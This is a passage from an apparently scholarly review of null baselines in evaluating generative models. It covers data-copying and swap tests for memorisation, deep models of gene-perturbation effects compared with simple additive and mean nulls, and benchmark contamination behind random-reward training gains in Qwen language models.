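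Molecule generators have the same problem. GuacaMol uses FCD, the chemical counterpart of FID, converted so that higher is better. A null that sampled molecules from the training set scored 0.929, while the best of five models scored 0.913. The null's novelty score was 0, but novelty only rules out exact copies, as AddCarbon showed. Brown, Fiscato and colleagues treat the training-set sampler as a guide to what a good model should score on FCD. The sampler is then both the null and the ceiling, so a skill score has no range in which to measure progress.

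### Which measures a finite sample can estimate

The strictest distances do not solve the problem because they are impossible to estimate. Aiyer and colleagues call a measure strongly evaluable if, given enough held-out data, some procedure can reliably pick the better of any two models, apart from a small error that more data can reduce. Weak evaluability allows the chosen model to be worse than the other by up to a fixed factor.

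| Measure | What held-out data allow |
|---|---|
| One bounded check, such as whether code passes a test | Estimation to any accuracy |
| The largest difference over a limited family of yes/no checks | Estimation to any accuracy |
| The largest difference over all possible yes/no checks (total variation distance) | Ranking to within a factor of 3 |
| KL divergence and the related Rényi divergences | No reliable ranking, even within a fixed factor |

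For a bounded check, the amount of data needed grows with the inverse square of the permitted error, so halving the error takes four times as much data. The table calls a family of checks limited if its VC dimension is finite. The VC dimension is the largest number of items that the checks can divide into "yes" and "no" in every possible way.

Total variation distance runs from 0 to 1. A memoriser of continuous data such as sounds is at distance 1 from the true distribution, because its outputs make up a negligible part of it. With enough data, the best procedure would reliably choose a model at distance 0.3 over the memoriser, since 3 × 0.3 is less than 1, but it might not choose one at distance 0.5.

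KL divergence is the average difference between the log-probabilities that the true distribution and the model give to real data. Rare events can dominate it, as they can dominate perplexity. Suppose two models differ only on two outputs, one that occurs once in a million times and one that almost never occurs. Model A gives both the right probabilities, and model B swaps them. Model B's divergence grows without limit as the smaller probability approaches zero. But a test set of 10,000 items has only about a 1% chance of containing either output, and without them the two models score the same. Counting only how often a model gives real data far too little probability, and ignoring the size of the error, doesn't solve the problem in general.

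Aiyer and colleagues do not analyse FID, which depends on a fixed set of averages. A large sample can therefore estimate it if the features are bounded, though Yang and colleagues point out that the covariances alone need far more than 2,048 images. According to the two theoretical results, measures that a small sample can estimate fail to detect memorisers, and measures that are sensitive to every difference can't be estimated. A tester worried about copying can avoid this dilemma by using the training set to test for copying directly.

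### The data-copying test

Meehan and colleagues' test needs the training set, a held-out set of real examples and a set of generated ones. It works as follows:

1. Choose a distance that reflects real similarity. For images, this usually means comparing features, not pixels.
2. For every held-out and every generated example, find the distance to the nearest training example.
3. Compare each of the m generated examples with each of the n held-out ones, and count the pairs in which the generated example is further from the training set. Call this count U. If the model matched the true distribution, U would be about mn/2.
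4. Convert the count to a standard score, Z = (U − mn/2) / √(mn(m + n + 1)/12). A strongly negative Z suggests copying and a strongly positive one suggests that the outputs are unrealistic.
5. Repeat this within separate regions of the data, found by a clustering program, and average the scores, weighted by each region's share of the held-out examples.

The last step is needed because a model may copy in one region and produce poor outputs in another, and the two effects would otherwise cancel. *Data-Copying in Generative Models* (Bhattacharjee, Dasgupta and Chaudhuri, 2023) notes that a model could still copy undetected in regions that the clustering fails to separate. Small regions also need a lot of held-out data. With 50 held-out images per category, Meehan and colleagues could use only three regions.

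In the experiment with the bell-curve model, FID barely changed however narrow the curves became, whereas the new test's score changed sharply and was close to zero at the best width.

### The objection and the swap test

Majhi and Bagchi (2026) object in *The Null Is the Hard Part* that outputs can be unusually close to the training set without any copying. Real examples are densest around typical cases, so a model that produces only typical outputs will be close to many real examples, whether or not it trained on them.

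A simulation used 200 training and 200 held-out points from a ten-dimensional normal distribution. One model never saw the training points and drew from a narrower normal distribution with the same centre. Its Z was −9.8, which would usually indicate severe copying. A model that copied a fifth of its outputs from the training set had a Z of only −3.7.

The objection also weakens Meehan and colleagues' original finding about BigGAN, an image generator with a setting that makes outputs more typical and less varied. The score indicated copying until they set the variety almost to its maximum. A generator that concentrates on typical images could produce the same pattern without copying, so the result is weak evidence that BigGAN copied.

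Majhi and Bagchi's alternative is a swap test. A model that hasn't memorised may favour the kind of image it trained on, but it has no reason to favour the particular images that ended up in the training set over held-out images from the same source. The null hypothesis is that, given the generated samples, the training and held-out images are exchangeable, which means that swapping their labels makes no systematic difference. The test has four steps:

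1. Choose a statistic that measures how much more the outputs resemble the training images than the held-out ones, and calculate it.
2. Pool equal numbers of training and held-out images, and randomly relabel half of them as "training".
3. Recalculate the statistic, and repeat the relabelling B times.
4. Calculate p = (1 + the number of relabellings with a statistic at least as large as the real one) / (1 + B).

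If the null hypothesis is true, p is 0.05 or less at most 5% of the time, for any statistic and any sample size.

#### A worked example

Suppose each image is a point on a line, with training images at 10, 40, 52 and 90 and held-out images at 25, 46, 58 and 75. The statistic is the number of outputs whose nearest real image is a training image. There are 70 ways to label four of the eight real images as "training", which is few enough to check them all.

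| Model | Outputs | Pairs in which the output is closer to the training set than the held-out image is | Outputs nearest to a training image | Swap test p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Produces only typical images | 42, 47, 50, 57 | 16 of 16 | 2 of 4 | 53/70 = 0.76 |
| Copies all four training images | 10.1, 40.1, 52.1, 90.1 | 16 of 16 | 4 of 4 | 1/70 = 0.01 |
| Copies one image four times | 40.1, 40.1, 40.1, 40.1 | 16 of 16 | 4 of 4 | 35/70 = 0.50 |

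The data-copying count is the same for all three models. The swap test does not flag the first model for copying. Its outputs are nearest to the images at 40, 46, 52 and 58, two of which are training images and two held out, and 53 of the 70 labellings make at least two of these four training images. For the model that copies all four training images, only the true labelling gives a statistic of 4.

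The last row shows that even endless copies of one image would not be significant, because the image at 40 has the label "training" in half of all labellings. In large datasets, each additional different image copied roughly halves the lowest possible p, so a model has to copy at least five different images before p can fall below 0.05. Majhi and Bagchi's experiments fit this calculation. When they planted copies of different training images among 500 outputs, their best statistics always detected ten copies but only sometimes detected five.

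#### Copying or leaning towards the training set

Majhi and Bagchi also tested small image generators, of which four clearly copied their training images and 24 copied practically none.

| Statistic | Null hypothesis | Copying models detected (of 4) | Other models flagged (of 24) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data-copying score | Original | 4 | 10 |
| Data-copying score | Swap test | 4 | 5 |
| Outputs nearest to a training image | Swap test | 4 | 7 |
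| Near-duplicates of training images, minus near-duplicates of held-out images | Swap test | 4 | 0 |

The near-duplicate count has an advantage in this comparison, because the same distance threshold defined which models were copying. The other statistics weren't simply wrong under the swap test, since Majhi and Bagchi explain that the flagged models did depend on their particular training images, without reproducing them. Near-duplicates are what matter for a claim about copyright or privacy, but this kind of dependence is also a fault when the claim is about generalisation, so the more sensitive statistics are informative there.

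The guarantee holds only if the held-out images are a random split from the same source. SVHN's official test set would break this condition because its images are easier. No random split exists for the image generator Stable Diffusion, so Majhi and Bagchi had to assume that images the model hadn't memorised were a fair match.

#### Testing single images

A swap test can't determine whether a model copies one particular image. Another test, which produces false alarms, is to generate outputs from the image's caption and check whether they resemble that image more than random ones. The outputs may resemble the image only because the caption describes it. When Majhi and Bagchi tried this test on 2,365 images that Stable Diffusion had not memorised, it flagged 596.

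One test for memorisation measured the median similarity between each suspected image and the outputs from its own prompts, then compared it with the same figure for images that the model had not memorised. It identified 36 of 61 images that a benchmark lists as memorised, using a procedure designed to keep the expected share of false identifications at or below 5%. Using the highest similarity instead of the median identified about 46, because a median misses images that the model copies only occasionally.

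## A worked case: predicting how cells respond to untested gene changes

Biologists learn what a gene does by switching it off or making it more active, then seeing how the cell responds. CRISPR, a technique for targeting chosen genes, lets them alter many genes in one experiment, each in its own group of cells. They then count the RNA molecules in each cell to measure the activity, or expression, of thousands of genes. Altering one gene often changes the expression of many others.

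Humans have about 20,000 protein-coding genes, which form about 200 million pairs, so no laboratory can test every combination. Several groups have trained models to predict the effects of untested gene changes. The tester names one or two genes to change, and the model predicts the expression of every measured gene. Counting RNA destroys the cell, so nobody can measure the same cell before and after the change. Testers instead compare average expression in the changed cells with average expression in control cells, in which no gene was targeted.

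### Three null baselines

- The no-change null predicts that altered cells look exactly like control cells.
- The mean null adds the average effect of all the alterations in the training data, whichever gene the tester names.
- The additive null applies only to pairs. It adds the effect of altering gene A alone to the effect of altering gene B alone.

Suppose a measured gene has an expression of 5.0 in control cells, 6.0 when gene A is altered and 5.5 when gene B is altered, and that the gene changes in the training set shift its expression by +0.2 on average. When A and B are both altered, the no-change null predicts 5.0, the mean null predicts 5.2 and the additive null predicts 5.0 + 1.0 + 0.5 = 6.5. Expression is on a logarithmic scale, so adding two effects means multiplying the underlying changes.

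If the true value is 6.1, the two genes' joint effect is smaller than the sum of their separate effects, an interaction biologists call buffering. If the joint effect is larger than the sum, the interaction is synergistic. The additive null can't predict either kind of interaction.

### Seven deep models against the nulls

Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025), in *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*, tested seven deep-learning models. Five of them (scGPT, scFoundation, scBERT, Geneformer and UCE) were foundation models pretrained on large collections of cell measurements. The other two were GEARS and CPA. scBERT, Geneformer and UCE were not designed for this task, so the researchers added a linear step to convert the models' internal representations into expression values.

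#### Pairs of genes

The data for pairs came from an experiment in which Norman and colleagues raised the activity of 100 genes one at a time and of 124 pairs in K562 cells, a leukaemia cell line. In each of five random splits, the models trained on all 100 single-gene changes and 62 of the pairs, and the other 62 pairs formed the test set. This is a combination split because the models had seen each gene in a test pair changed on its own.

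The main score was the distance between the predicted values ŷ and the measured values y for the 1,000 genes with the highest expression in control cells:

error = √ Σ (ŷ − y)²

All seven models had substantially larger errors than the additive null, which did not even use the 62 training pairs. The result was the same for other sets of measured genes and for a score based on correlation.

A model could still be useful if it identified which genes interact. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues found 5,035 interactions among 124,000 combinations of a gene pair and a measured gene, or about 4%. They counted a model as predicting an interaction wherever its output differed from the additive prediction by more than a threshold, and tried every threshold. No model did better than the no-change null.

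A null that predicts no change can still predict interactions correctly, because it differs from the additive prediction. The difference is largest where the two separate effects add up to a large change. The null always implies that the joint effect is smaller than that sum, which is buffering. This is often right, because buffering was more common than synergy, at 2.3% of all values against 0.6%. The deep models also predicted mostly buffering. They rarely predicted synergy, and were rarely right when they did.

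One likely reason is that some models barely used the information about which genes were altered. For most measured genes, scGPT, UCE and scBERT predicted the same value whichever genes were altered, and the predictions of GEARS and scFoundation varied much less than the real values.

#### Genes never altered in training

A second test used three datasets in which biologists had reduced the activity of single genes. The researchers held out some of these genes entirely. GEARS predicts the effect of a new gene from a database of gene functions, while the foundation models are supposed to have learned how genes are related during pretraining. The researchers left out CPA, which can't predict the effect of a new gene, and scFoundation, which needed measurements that the datasets lacked.

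The nulls were the mean null and a simple linear model:

Y ≈ G W Pᵀ + b

Y holds the expression values, with a row for each measured gene and a column for each altered gene. The vector b holds each measured gene's mean over the training alterations. Each row of G describes a measured gene in ten numbers, which come from the main patterns in the training data. Each row of P describes an altered gene, also in ten numbers. W is a small matrix fitted to the training data, and if it is zero, the prediction is the mean null. For a gene that wasn't altered in the training data, the model uses the gene's row of G as its row of P.

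None of the deep models consistently beat either null. Only the same linear model with P taken from a different experiment, usually in another type of cell, consistently beat everything else. The data therefore contain predictable structure beyond the average effect. But its predictions were easier to make, because many of the held-out genes had already been altered in the other experiment.

Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues asked the models' developers to review their code, to guard against running the models badly. They also suggest why earlier papers reported better results. For instance, the linear model in scGPT's original evaluation seems to have predicted no change for every new gene, which makes it a much weaker null.

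### Why the average scores so well

The mean null ignores which gene was altered, so its success needs an explanation. In *Systema*, Viñas Torné, Wiatrak and colleagues (2025) looked for an explanation across ten datasets. They tested GEARS, scGPT and CPA, mainly using Pearson delta, which is the correlation across genes between the predicted change, ŷ − c, and the measured change, y − c, where c is the average control profile. For single genes absent from training, the mean null had the highest score on all ten datasets.

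This happens because cells with different gene changes often differ from control cells in the same ways, which Viñas Torné and colleagues call systematic variation. Sometimes the choice of genes causes it. Norman and colleagues chose genes involved in cell division and growth, so many of the changes had similar effects. A general response to damage can also cause it. In a dataset from the RPE1 cell line, 46% of altered cells were in the phase before DNA copying begins, compared with 25% of control cells, probably because many of the changes damaged the chromosomes and the cells stopped dividing.

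Holding out genes doesn't remove this shared structure, because the held-out genes produce the same general shift. To measure it, the researchers calculated the cosine similarity between each alteration's effect and the average effect, which is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are unrelated. The similarity averaged 0.76 in one widely used dataset, 0.50 in Norman's and 0.32 in a large K562 dataset by Replogle and colleagues. Across the ten datasets, this average similarity had a correlation with Pearson delta of 0.95 for GEARS and 0.91 for scGPT, so the models tended to score higher on datasets where individual effects were closer to the average effect.

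That correlation doesn't prove that systematic variation causes the high scores, but an experiment by Mejia, Miller and colleagues (2025) in *Diversity by Design* supports that explanation. They artificially moved the control average towards or away from the average of the altered cells. The mean null scored better the further apart the two averages were, even though the altered cells had not changed.

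Chance errors in the control average can inflate the score too. If the control value for one gene is 0.1 too high, both the predicted and the measured change come out 0.1 too low, and the shared error looks like agreement. *OCCAM* (Bendidi, Kenyon-Dean and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by subtracting one set of control cells from the predictions and a different set from the measurements.

#### Measuring from the average altered cell

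Viñas Torné and colleagues propose measuring changes from the average of the altered cells instead. An invented example with four measured genes shows the effect. The first four columns give changes from the control cells, and the mean null predicts the average effect of all alterations.

| | Gene 1 | Gene 2 | Gene 3 | Gene 4 | Correlation, measured from controls | Correlation, measured from the average altered cell |
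|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True effect | 3 | 1 | −2 | −2 | | |
| Mean null | 2 | 2 | −2 | −2 | 0.94 | Undefined |
| Model | 3 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0.82 | 0.82 |

The mean null scores higher than the model when changes are measured from controls. When they are measured from the average altered cell, the null predicts zero for every gene, so its correlation is undefined, while the model gets credit for correctly predicting that this alteration raises gene 1 more than most do and gene 2 less. In real data, the null usually still gets a score because it averages over cells while the reference averages over alterations, but that score carries no information about the altered gene.

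The ranking of the real models changed in the same way. The mean null lost its lead, and scGPT scored slightly higher than the other methods for single genes, though all the scores were low. For pairs in which neither gene was in the training data, only GEARS and scGPT avoided negative scores. When the training data included one or both genes, a null that averages the two single-gene profiles was among the best methods, along with GEARS and scGPT.

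Even with the new reference, correlation ignores the size of an effect, and it mostly measures noise when a gene change has a weak effect. Changing the reference doesn't affect squared error, because the reference cancels out when the prediction is subtracted from the measurement. The objection about systematic variation therefore doesn't apply to the main error score that Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues used. The simple nulls still did about as well as the models on squared error.

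Another test in the same study measures whether a prediction is closer to the true result for its own gene than to the results for other genes. On average, the models barely beat the mean null. But scGPT was clearly better for some groups of genes, such as those for ribosomes, the cell's protein factories. It also distinguished genes whose alteration damages chromosomes from those whose alteration doesn't, with an AUC of 0.73. It had evidently learned something specific, but not enough to predict the effects of altering most genes well.

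### The same predictions under two metrics

Some papers report how well predictions correlate with total expression, without subtracting anything. *The Delta Gap* (Gao, 2026) compares this correlation with the one for the change from control cells, using 509 held-out genes from a K562 dataset by Replogle and colleagues.

| | Correlation with total expression | Correlation with the change |
|---|---|---|
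| GEARS | 0.977 | 0.076 |
| Mean null | 0.986 | 0.267 |

The first column is high for both because some genes are always far more active than others, and any prediction close to the control profile reproduces those differences. Gao gives a standard deviation of about 0.8 for expression across genes in control cells and about 0.05 for the changes. If the changes are unrelated to a gene's usual expression, the no-change null would have a correlation of about 0.8 / √(0.8² + 0.05²) = 0.998. A score of 0.977, though high, is therefore lower than the null's.

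In the second column, the mean null's 0.267 reflects systematic variation, not effects specific to particular genes. GEARS, as trained here, scored lower, which suggests that it failed to reproduce even the general shift. The training objective seems to be part of the cause. When Gao retrained GEARS with an extra reward for predicting changes, its correlation rose to 0.179, still below the null.

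This single-author preprint used only 30 cells per alteration, and another of its tables lists 0.082 and 0.201 for the same comparison, with no explanation for the difference. The large gap between the two metrics is credible because it follows from the arithmetic, but the exact ratio between GEARS and the null is less certain.

The preprint also claims that a model trained on K562 cells transfers to a different cell line. It labels the cells in Norman's dataset as A549, a lung cancer line, but Ahlmann-Eltze et al. and Bendidi et al. both describe them as K562. If they are K562, the two datasets come from the same cell line, and the result is not evidence of transfer between cell lines.

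### The argument that the metrics were at fault

*Deep Learning-Based Genetic Perturbation Models Do Outperform Uninformative Baselines on Well-Calibrated Metrics* (Miller et al., 2025) argues that the poor results for deep models come largely from the metrics. It examines 13 metrics on 14 datasets, using negative and positive controls. A negative control is a prediction that should score badly, such as the mean null, and a positive control is one that should score well because it contains real information about the gene change. If a metric scores both controls about the same, a tie between a model and the null on that metric means little.

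As a positive control, Mejia and colleagues divided the cells with the same alteration into two random halves and used the average of one half to predict the other. On the Replogle data, this prediction did worse on ordinary squared error than both the mean null and the no-change null, even though it was the only one of the three with any information about the specific alteration.

For example, suppose 10 of 1,000 measured genes differ from the average altered cell by 1 unit, and noise adds a variance of 0.02 to each gene in each half.

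| | Mean squared error, all 1,000 genes | Mean squared error, the 10 affected genes |
|---|---|---|
| Mean null | 0.01 + 0.02 = 0.03 | 1 + 0.02 = 1.02 |
| Duplicate | 0.02 + 0.02 = 0.04 | 0.02 + 0.02 = 0.04 |

The mean null averages over so many cells that it has almost no noise of its own. Over 1,000 genes, this advantage outweighs the error from the 10 genes it gets wrong. A skill score on the first metric would be meaningless because the supposed ceiling performs worse than the null.

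To address this, they weight the genes. For each alteration, they measure how strongly each gene's level differs from its level under all the other alterations, rescale these values to run from 0 to 1, square them, and divide each square by the sum of the squares to get the weights w. The weighted error is Σ w(y − ŷ)². With these weights, the duplicate did best, the mean null came second and the no-change null came last.

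Miller and colleagues report that weighted metrics and rank-based metrics consistently separated the controls, while ordinary squared error and Pearson delta often did not. On the metrics that separated the controls, deep models beat the no-change, mean and linear nulls, and sometimes the additive null.

Choosing a metric this way is legitimate because the choice depends on the controls and not on which model wins. It also addresses a weakness in the earlier comparisons, since ordinary squared error can hide useful predictions about a few genes. But the metric gives most weight to genes that the mean null is bound to get wrong, so a model needs only a little specific knowledge to beat the null on them. The metric also only lightly penalises a model for wrongly predicting changes in unaffected genes. In their slides *Benchmarking perturbation predictions*, Huber and Ahlmann-Eltze (2025) object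 more strongly to scores that count only the most affected genes, because those scores include no negative examples.

Some models still perform poorly under calibrated metrics. Mejia and colleagues found that GEARS did reasonably well on pairs but struggled to beat the mean null on new genes. When they retrained it to minimise the weighted error, its score on pairs rose from −0.07 to 0.56 on a weighted version of R², on which the mean null can't score above zero. The gain on new genes was smaller, though the retrained model beat the mean null on the 5% of alterations that affected the most genes.

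### Disagreements about metrics and about models

Two studies from 2026 help to sort out these disagreements. *A systematic comparison of single-cell perturbation response prediction models* (Li, You and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 methods on 25 datasets with 24 metrics. When an alteration had a weak effect, the methods scored best on total expression, because the cells hardly changed, and worst on the predicted change in expression. For pairs with at least one gene in the training data, additive and linear nulls often beat the deep models, as in the 2025 study. However, a deep model called PerturbNet was clearly the best at predicting which genes respond most to an alteration. For single-gene alterations, its predicted lists overlapped with the true ones by 56% on average, while most other methods failed on several datasets.

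The dispute over single genes is therefore largely about metrics. GEARS and scGPT score worse than the mean null when changes are measured from control cells, but scGPT scores slightly better than the null when they are measured from the average altered cell. Both results can be correct, because the first score rewards predicting the general shift and the second rewards predicting only what is specific to the gene. Researchers mostly agree that existing models predict these specific effects poorly.

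For pairs of gene changes, the disagreement is partly about models. Bendidi and colleagues built OCCAM, a fairly simple neural network trained only on single-gene changes. To predict the effect of a pair, it applies one change to a control cell and then the other to the result, repeats this in the opposite order, and averages the two predictions. They tested it on 111 pairs from Norman's dataset.

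| | OCCAM | Additive null |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation with the change (higher is better) | 0.853 | 0.833 |
| Mean absolute error (lower is better) | 0.01225 | 0.01465 |
| Overlap with the truly affected genes (higher is better) | 0.281 | 0.283 |

OCCAM's error is 16% lower than the additive null's. The null did better on a fourth measure, which tests whether a prediction matches its own pair better than other pairs. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues also scored error and correlation on this dataset, so a change of metric alone is unlikely to explain why OCCAM beat the additive null when the earlier models did not. However, the studies used different test pairs, and OCCAM's developers tested the model themselves.

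OCCAM's lead also doesn't prove that it has learned how genes interact. The additive null sums two measured effects, including their noise, so a model that only smooths out noise could beat it. OCCAM had a lower error than the null even on pairs whose effects do add up, and its error on those pairs was slightly lower than that of a repeat measurement, which suggests that smoothing plays a part. Its lead in correlation was about twice as large on pairs that depart from the additive rule (0.026 against 0.013), so smoothing may not explain all of it. An additive null with smoothed single-gene effects would be a fairer test.

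OCCAM also did well when the tested genes had been altered in other cell lines but not in HepG2, the liver-derived line being tested. Its correlation with the change was 0.400, against 0.233 for a null that copies the same gene's effect from the other cell lines and 0.372 for a repeat measurement. With the repeat measurement as the ceiling, the skill score would be 1.2. The repeat measurement is a useful positive control, but it isn't a true ceiling because it is noisy and a model that averages over more data can do better.

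The choice of metric mattered again when OCCAM and four other deep models were tested on a cell line and a measurement method that were both new to them. Their errors were 0.14 to 0.20, at least ten times the error of 0.014 from predicting the average control cell. Yet OCCAM was better than any null at matching predictions to the right gene, scoring 0.64 compared with 0.57 for copying effects from other cell lines and 0.5 for chance. OCCAM might therefore help a biologist choose the next gene to test, but assuming no change would give more accurate expression values.

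## Language models whose training data is unknown

Testers in the gene studies could hold out an alteration because they chose which alterations the models trained on. Testers of large language models rarely have that control. Alibaba's Qwen models were trained on up to 36 trillion tokens. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) note in *Reasoning or Memorization?* that removing public test questions from collections of this size is notoriously difficult. Many developers also keep their training data secret.

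When a model's training data is unknown, "out of distribution" loses its plain meaning. A test is out of distribution if it differs from the training data in a stated respect, and nobody can state how a test differs from data they can't see. Publishing the data would only partly help, because a collection that covers much of the public web may contain examples similar to even an unusual question.

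Testers can still make narrower claims about individual test items. An item may be absent from the data used for fine-tuning, the shorter round of training on chosen examples that follows pretraining. Its authors may have written it after the model's training ended, kept it private, or newly generated it with a program. None of these claims establishes that the kind of problem is new to the model, which is what people usually want to know.

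### Words that pretraining had already covered

Novelty relative to the fine-tuning data is the weakest of these claims, as combination splits such as COGS show. The COGS training sentences use "hedgehog" only as a subject, so its use as an object is new to a network trained from scratch. A pretrained model's pretraining data, however, probably included sentences with "hedgehog" as an object, such as ones about people feeding or photographing hedgehogs.

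Kim, Linzen and Smolensky (2022) argued that exposure to the held-out words during pretraining inflates models' scores. Scores fell when they replaced those words with novel strings, which pretraining can't have covered. Sun, Williams and Hupkes (2023) also found, in *The Validity of Evaluation Results*, that the choice of words can strongly affect an evaluation's conclusions.

A novel string can also lower performance simply because it is unusual. An in-distribution control, with other novel strings that appear in both roles during fine-tuning, would show how much of the drop this explains.

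### When random rewards raise scores

Hidden exposure can also make a training method look better than it is. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards is a common way to improve mathematical reasoning. The model writes several answers to each problem, a program gives each answer a reward of 1 if the final result is correct and 0 otherwise, and training makes the rewarded answers more likely.

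In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with either correct or random rewards and tested it on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. Correct rewards raised accuracy by 29.1 percentage points, and random rewards, which contain no information about which answers are right, raised it by 21.4.

Training on random rewards is a null baseline for a training method. Correct rewards added only 7.7 points over this baseline, and about three quarters of the apparent improvement required no information about the right answers.

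In theory, random rewards should not help at all. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of errors in reward programs, explain that random errors multiply the learning signal by

J = 1 − (share of wrong answers that get a reward) − (share of right answers that get none).

If a coin toss decides each reward, both shares are 0.5 and J is 0, so the model should drift without improving. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi list, reversing the rewards on half of the questions led to no learning, which fits this prediction. When Wu and colleagues repeated the random-reward experiment, Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved noticeably, but Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a similarly sized model from Meta, improved little or got worse.

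The official chat template, which wraps each question in a fixed format, greatly lowered the untrained Qwen model's score. Wu and colleagues found that much of the apparent gain from training only brought the model up to the score it already had without the template. A fair comparison therefore uses the untrained model's score with its best prompt as the baseline.

#### Had Qwen memorised the problems?

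Wu and colleagues tested for contamination by giving models the first 60% of each problem and counting how often the models wrote the remaining 40% word for word.

| Test | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 21.2% | 3.8% |
| AMC (83 problems) | 42.2% | 33.7% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 (30 problems) | 20.0% | 13.3% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 (30 problems) | 0% | 0% | 0% |
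| MinervaMath | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 version | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Llama's completion rates are a rough null baseline because they show how often a model can guess an ending. Some endings are easy to guess, as Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Llama both completed 5% of LiveMathBench when given 80% of each problem. But guessing can't explain Qwen's 54.6% on MATH-500, especially as its rate fell to zero on the 2025 tests, which came out after the Qwen2.5 models.

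Asking a model to answer from only part of a problem is in effect a blind baseline. Qwen2.5-Math-7B correctly answered 53.6% of the MATH-500 problems from the first 60% of the text, while Llama correctly answered 2.4%.

#### A test that nobody could have memorised

MATH-500 clearly does not test Qwen2.5 on new problems. Wu and colleagues generated a test called RandomCalculation to examine whether memory also explains the gain from random rewards. Their program combines whole numbers up to 100, and fractions, squares and cubes made from them, into expressions that take 1 to 20 steps to evaluate.

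The answers often have many decimal places, so a reward for exact matches would almost never be given. The researchers instead used a reward that falls as the error grows:

r = 1 − 0.5 · min(|a − b|, 1) − 0.5 · min(|a − b| / (|b| + ε), 1)

Here a is the model's answer, b is the correct one and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. If the correct answer is 100, an answer of 100.4 scores about 0.80 and 150 scores 0.25.

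Qwen2.5-Math-7B was trained on 700 five-step problems and validated on 300 others, and the same was then done with ten-step problems. With correct rewards, the model improved steadily and eventually surpassed the best of 16 attempts by the original model. Reversed rewards quickly ruined its performance. Random rewards made training unstable and gave at most a small gain on the five-step problems, which faded on the ten-step ones.

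Wu and colleagues conclude that contamination produced the gain on MATH-500 and that Qwen's general strength in mathematics did not. Their experiment supports the first claim better than the second. Ten-step calculations are both new to the model and hard for it, so the result would be the same if random rewards helped the model only where it was already strong.

### Three explanations for the gain

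#### Clipping

One explanation is that the training algorithm limits how much credit an update can give for changing a token's probability, usually to a change of 20% in either direction. Once a probability has risen by more than 20%, raising it further earns no more credit, but lowering it still counts. The reverse is true after a fall of more than 20%.

For a token with a probability of 0.5, the limits are 0.4 and 0.6, and the corrections roughly balance. A token at 0.85 would have to reach 1.02 to hit the upper limit, which is impossible, so it gets only the upward correction. Random rewards would then strengthen tokens to which the model already gives a high probability. Shao and colleagues proposed this mechanism, and Wu and colleagues combine it with contamination. Memorised answers have high probabilities, whereas tokens in the ten-step calculations typically had a probability of 0.5.

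Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, tested whether the gain from random rewards depends on clipping by training without it. Qwen2.5-Math-7B often improved in these runs, and sometimes got worse with clipping. Clipping never affected more than 0.2% of tokens. They calculate that the ordinary training signal was at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping, but this is weaker evidence than the runs without clipping, because random updates tend to cancel over time while even a small bias can accumulate. Clipping may contribute to the gain, but it doesn't seem to be necessary.

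#### Model strength

Chen and colleagues instead propose that random rewards help models that already get most of the training problems right. Their main example is R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a Llama model trained on the answers of a stronger reasoning model. When it was trained with random rewards and no clipping, its MATH-500 accuracy rose from 65.6% to 76.6% within 100 steps, before training broke down at around step 150. It also improved with clipping. The smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which may also be contaminated, did not show a similar gain.

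These results show that the effect isn't limited to Qwen, but they don't rule out contamination. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the Llama model's base and the teacher model that supplied its training answers both show contamination on MATH-500. The small Qwen model may simply have memorised less than the larger one.

The mathematical argument also has a gap. Suppose the model writes G answers to a problem and n of them are right. Correct rewards, measured from the group's average, give the right answers a total push of n(G − n)/G. Chen and colleagues call the part of this push that is lost when rewards are random "damage", and calculate that it averages n(G − n)/G, the same as the total push. With 16 answers, the average damage is 4 if half are right and 1.75 if 14 are right, so the damage is smaller for strong models.

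The average damage from random rewards equals the whole of the original push, so they give right answers no push on average, however strong the model is. Strong models lose less only because they had less to gain. The formula helps explain why training is steadier for strong models, but not why their accuracy rises.

#### Memorised answers

Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, looked for signs of memorisation inside the models. As Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained on incorrect rewards, its perplexity fell on the MATH-500 answers but rose on the full text, meaning that it predicted the answers better and the text as a whole worse. In Llama and OLMo, another open model, both measures rose.

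They also copied internal activations from the trained model into the original one, layer by layer. This restored many correct answers in Qwen but few in Llama. In Qwen, the number restored dropped sharply after layer 20. Strengthening or weakening certain neurons raised or lowered Qwen's performance on the contaminated tests. The newer Qwen3-8B showed the same signs of contamination as Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

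These experiments locate a change inside the model, but the researchers partly assumed its cause when they chose their examples. They treated every question that the model got wrong before training and right afterwards as leaked, although learning the answer format could have the same effect. They themselves think format explains the small gain on LiveMathBench, where the same questions improved whether the rewards were correct, incorrect or random.

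The MinervaMath result is also hard to explain by contamination. MinervaMath was one of the two benchmarks with the largest changes under these rewards, yet Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete only 0.4% of its problems in the test by Wu and colleagues. Either the model had memorised the answers without the exact wording of the problems, or something else produced the gain.

Contamination is the best-supported explanation for much of Qwen's gain on MATH-500 from random rewards, but nobody has cleanly separated its effect from that of model strength. Freshly generated problems that Qwen already gets mostly right could separate the two, and might be found among the shorter RandomCalculation problems. Random rewards should help on such problems if model strength is enough to produce the gain, but not if the gain comes from memorisation.

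### A contamination audit of 20 benchmarks

Contamination has persisted since the Qwen2.5 models were released in 2024. In *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (November 2026), Qin, Xie and colleagues audited four public base models, meaning models released after pretraining but before fine-tuning for conversation.

Wu and colleagues had supplied the start of each problem, so a model could in principle infer some of the rest. The new audit avoided this by giving the model a few solved examples and one test question, then letting it keep writing after it had answered. Some models then wrote out other questions from the same test, in order and with their answers. One reproduced the misspelling "examble" from a programming problem.

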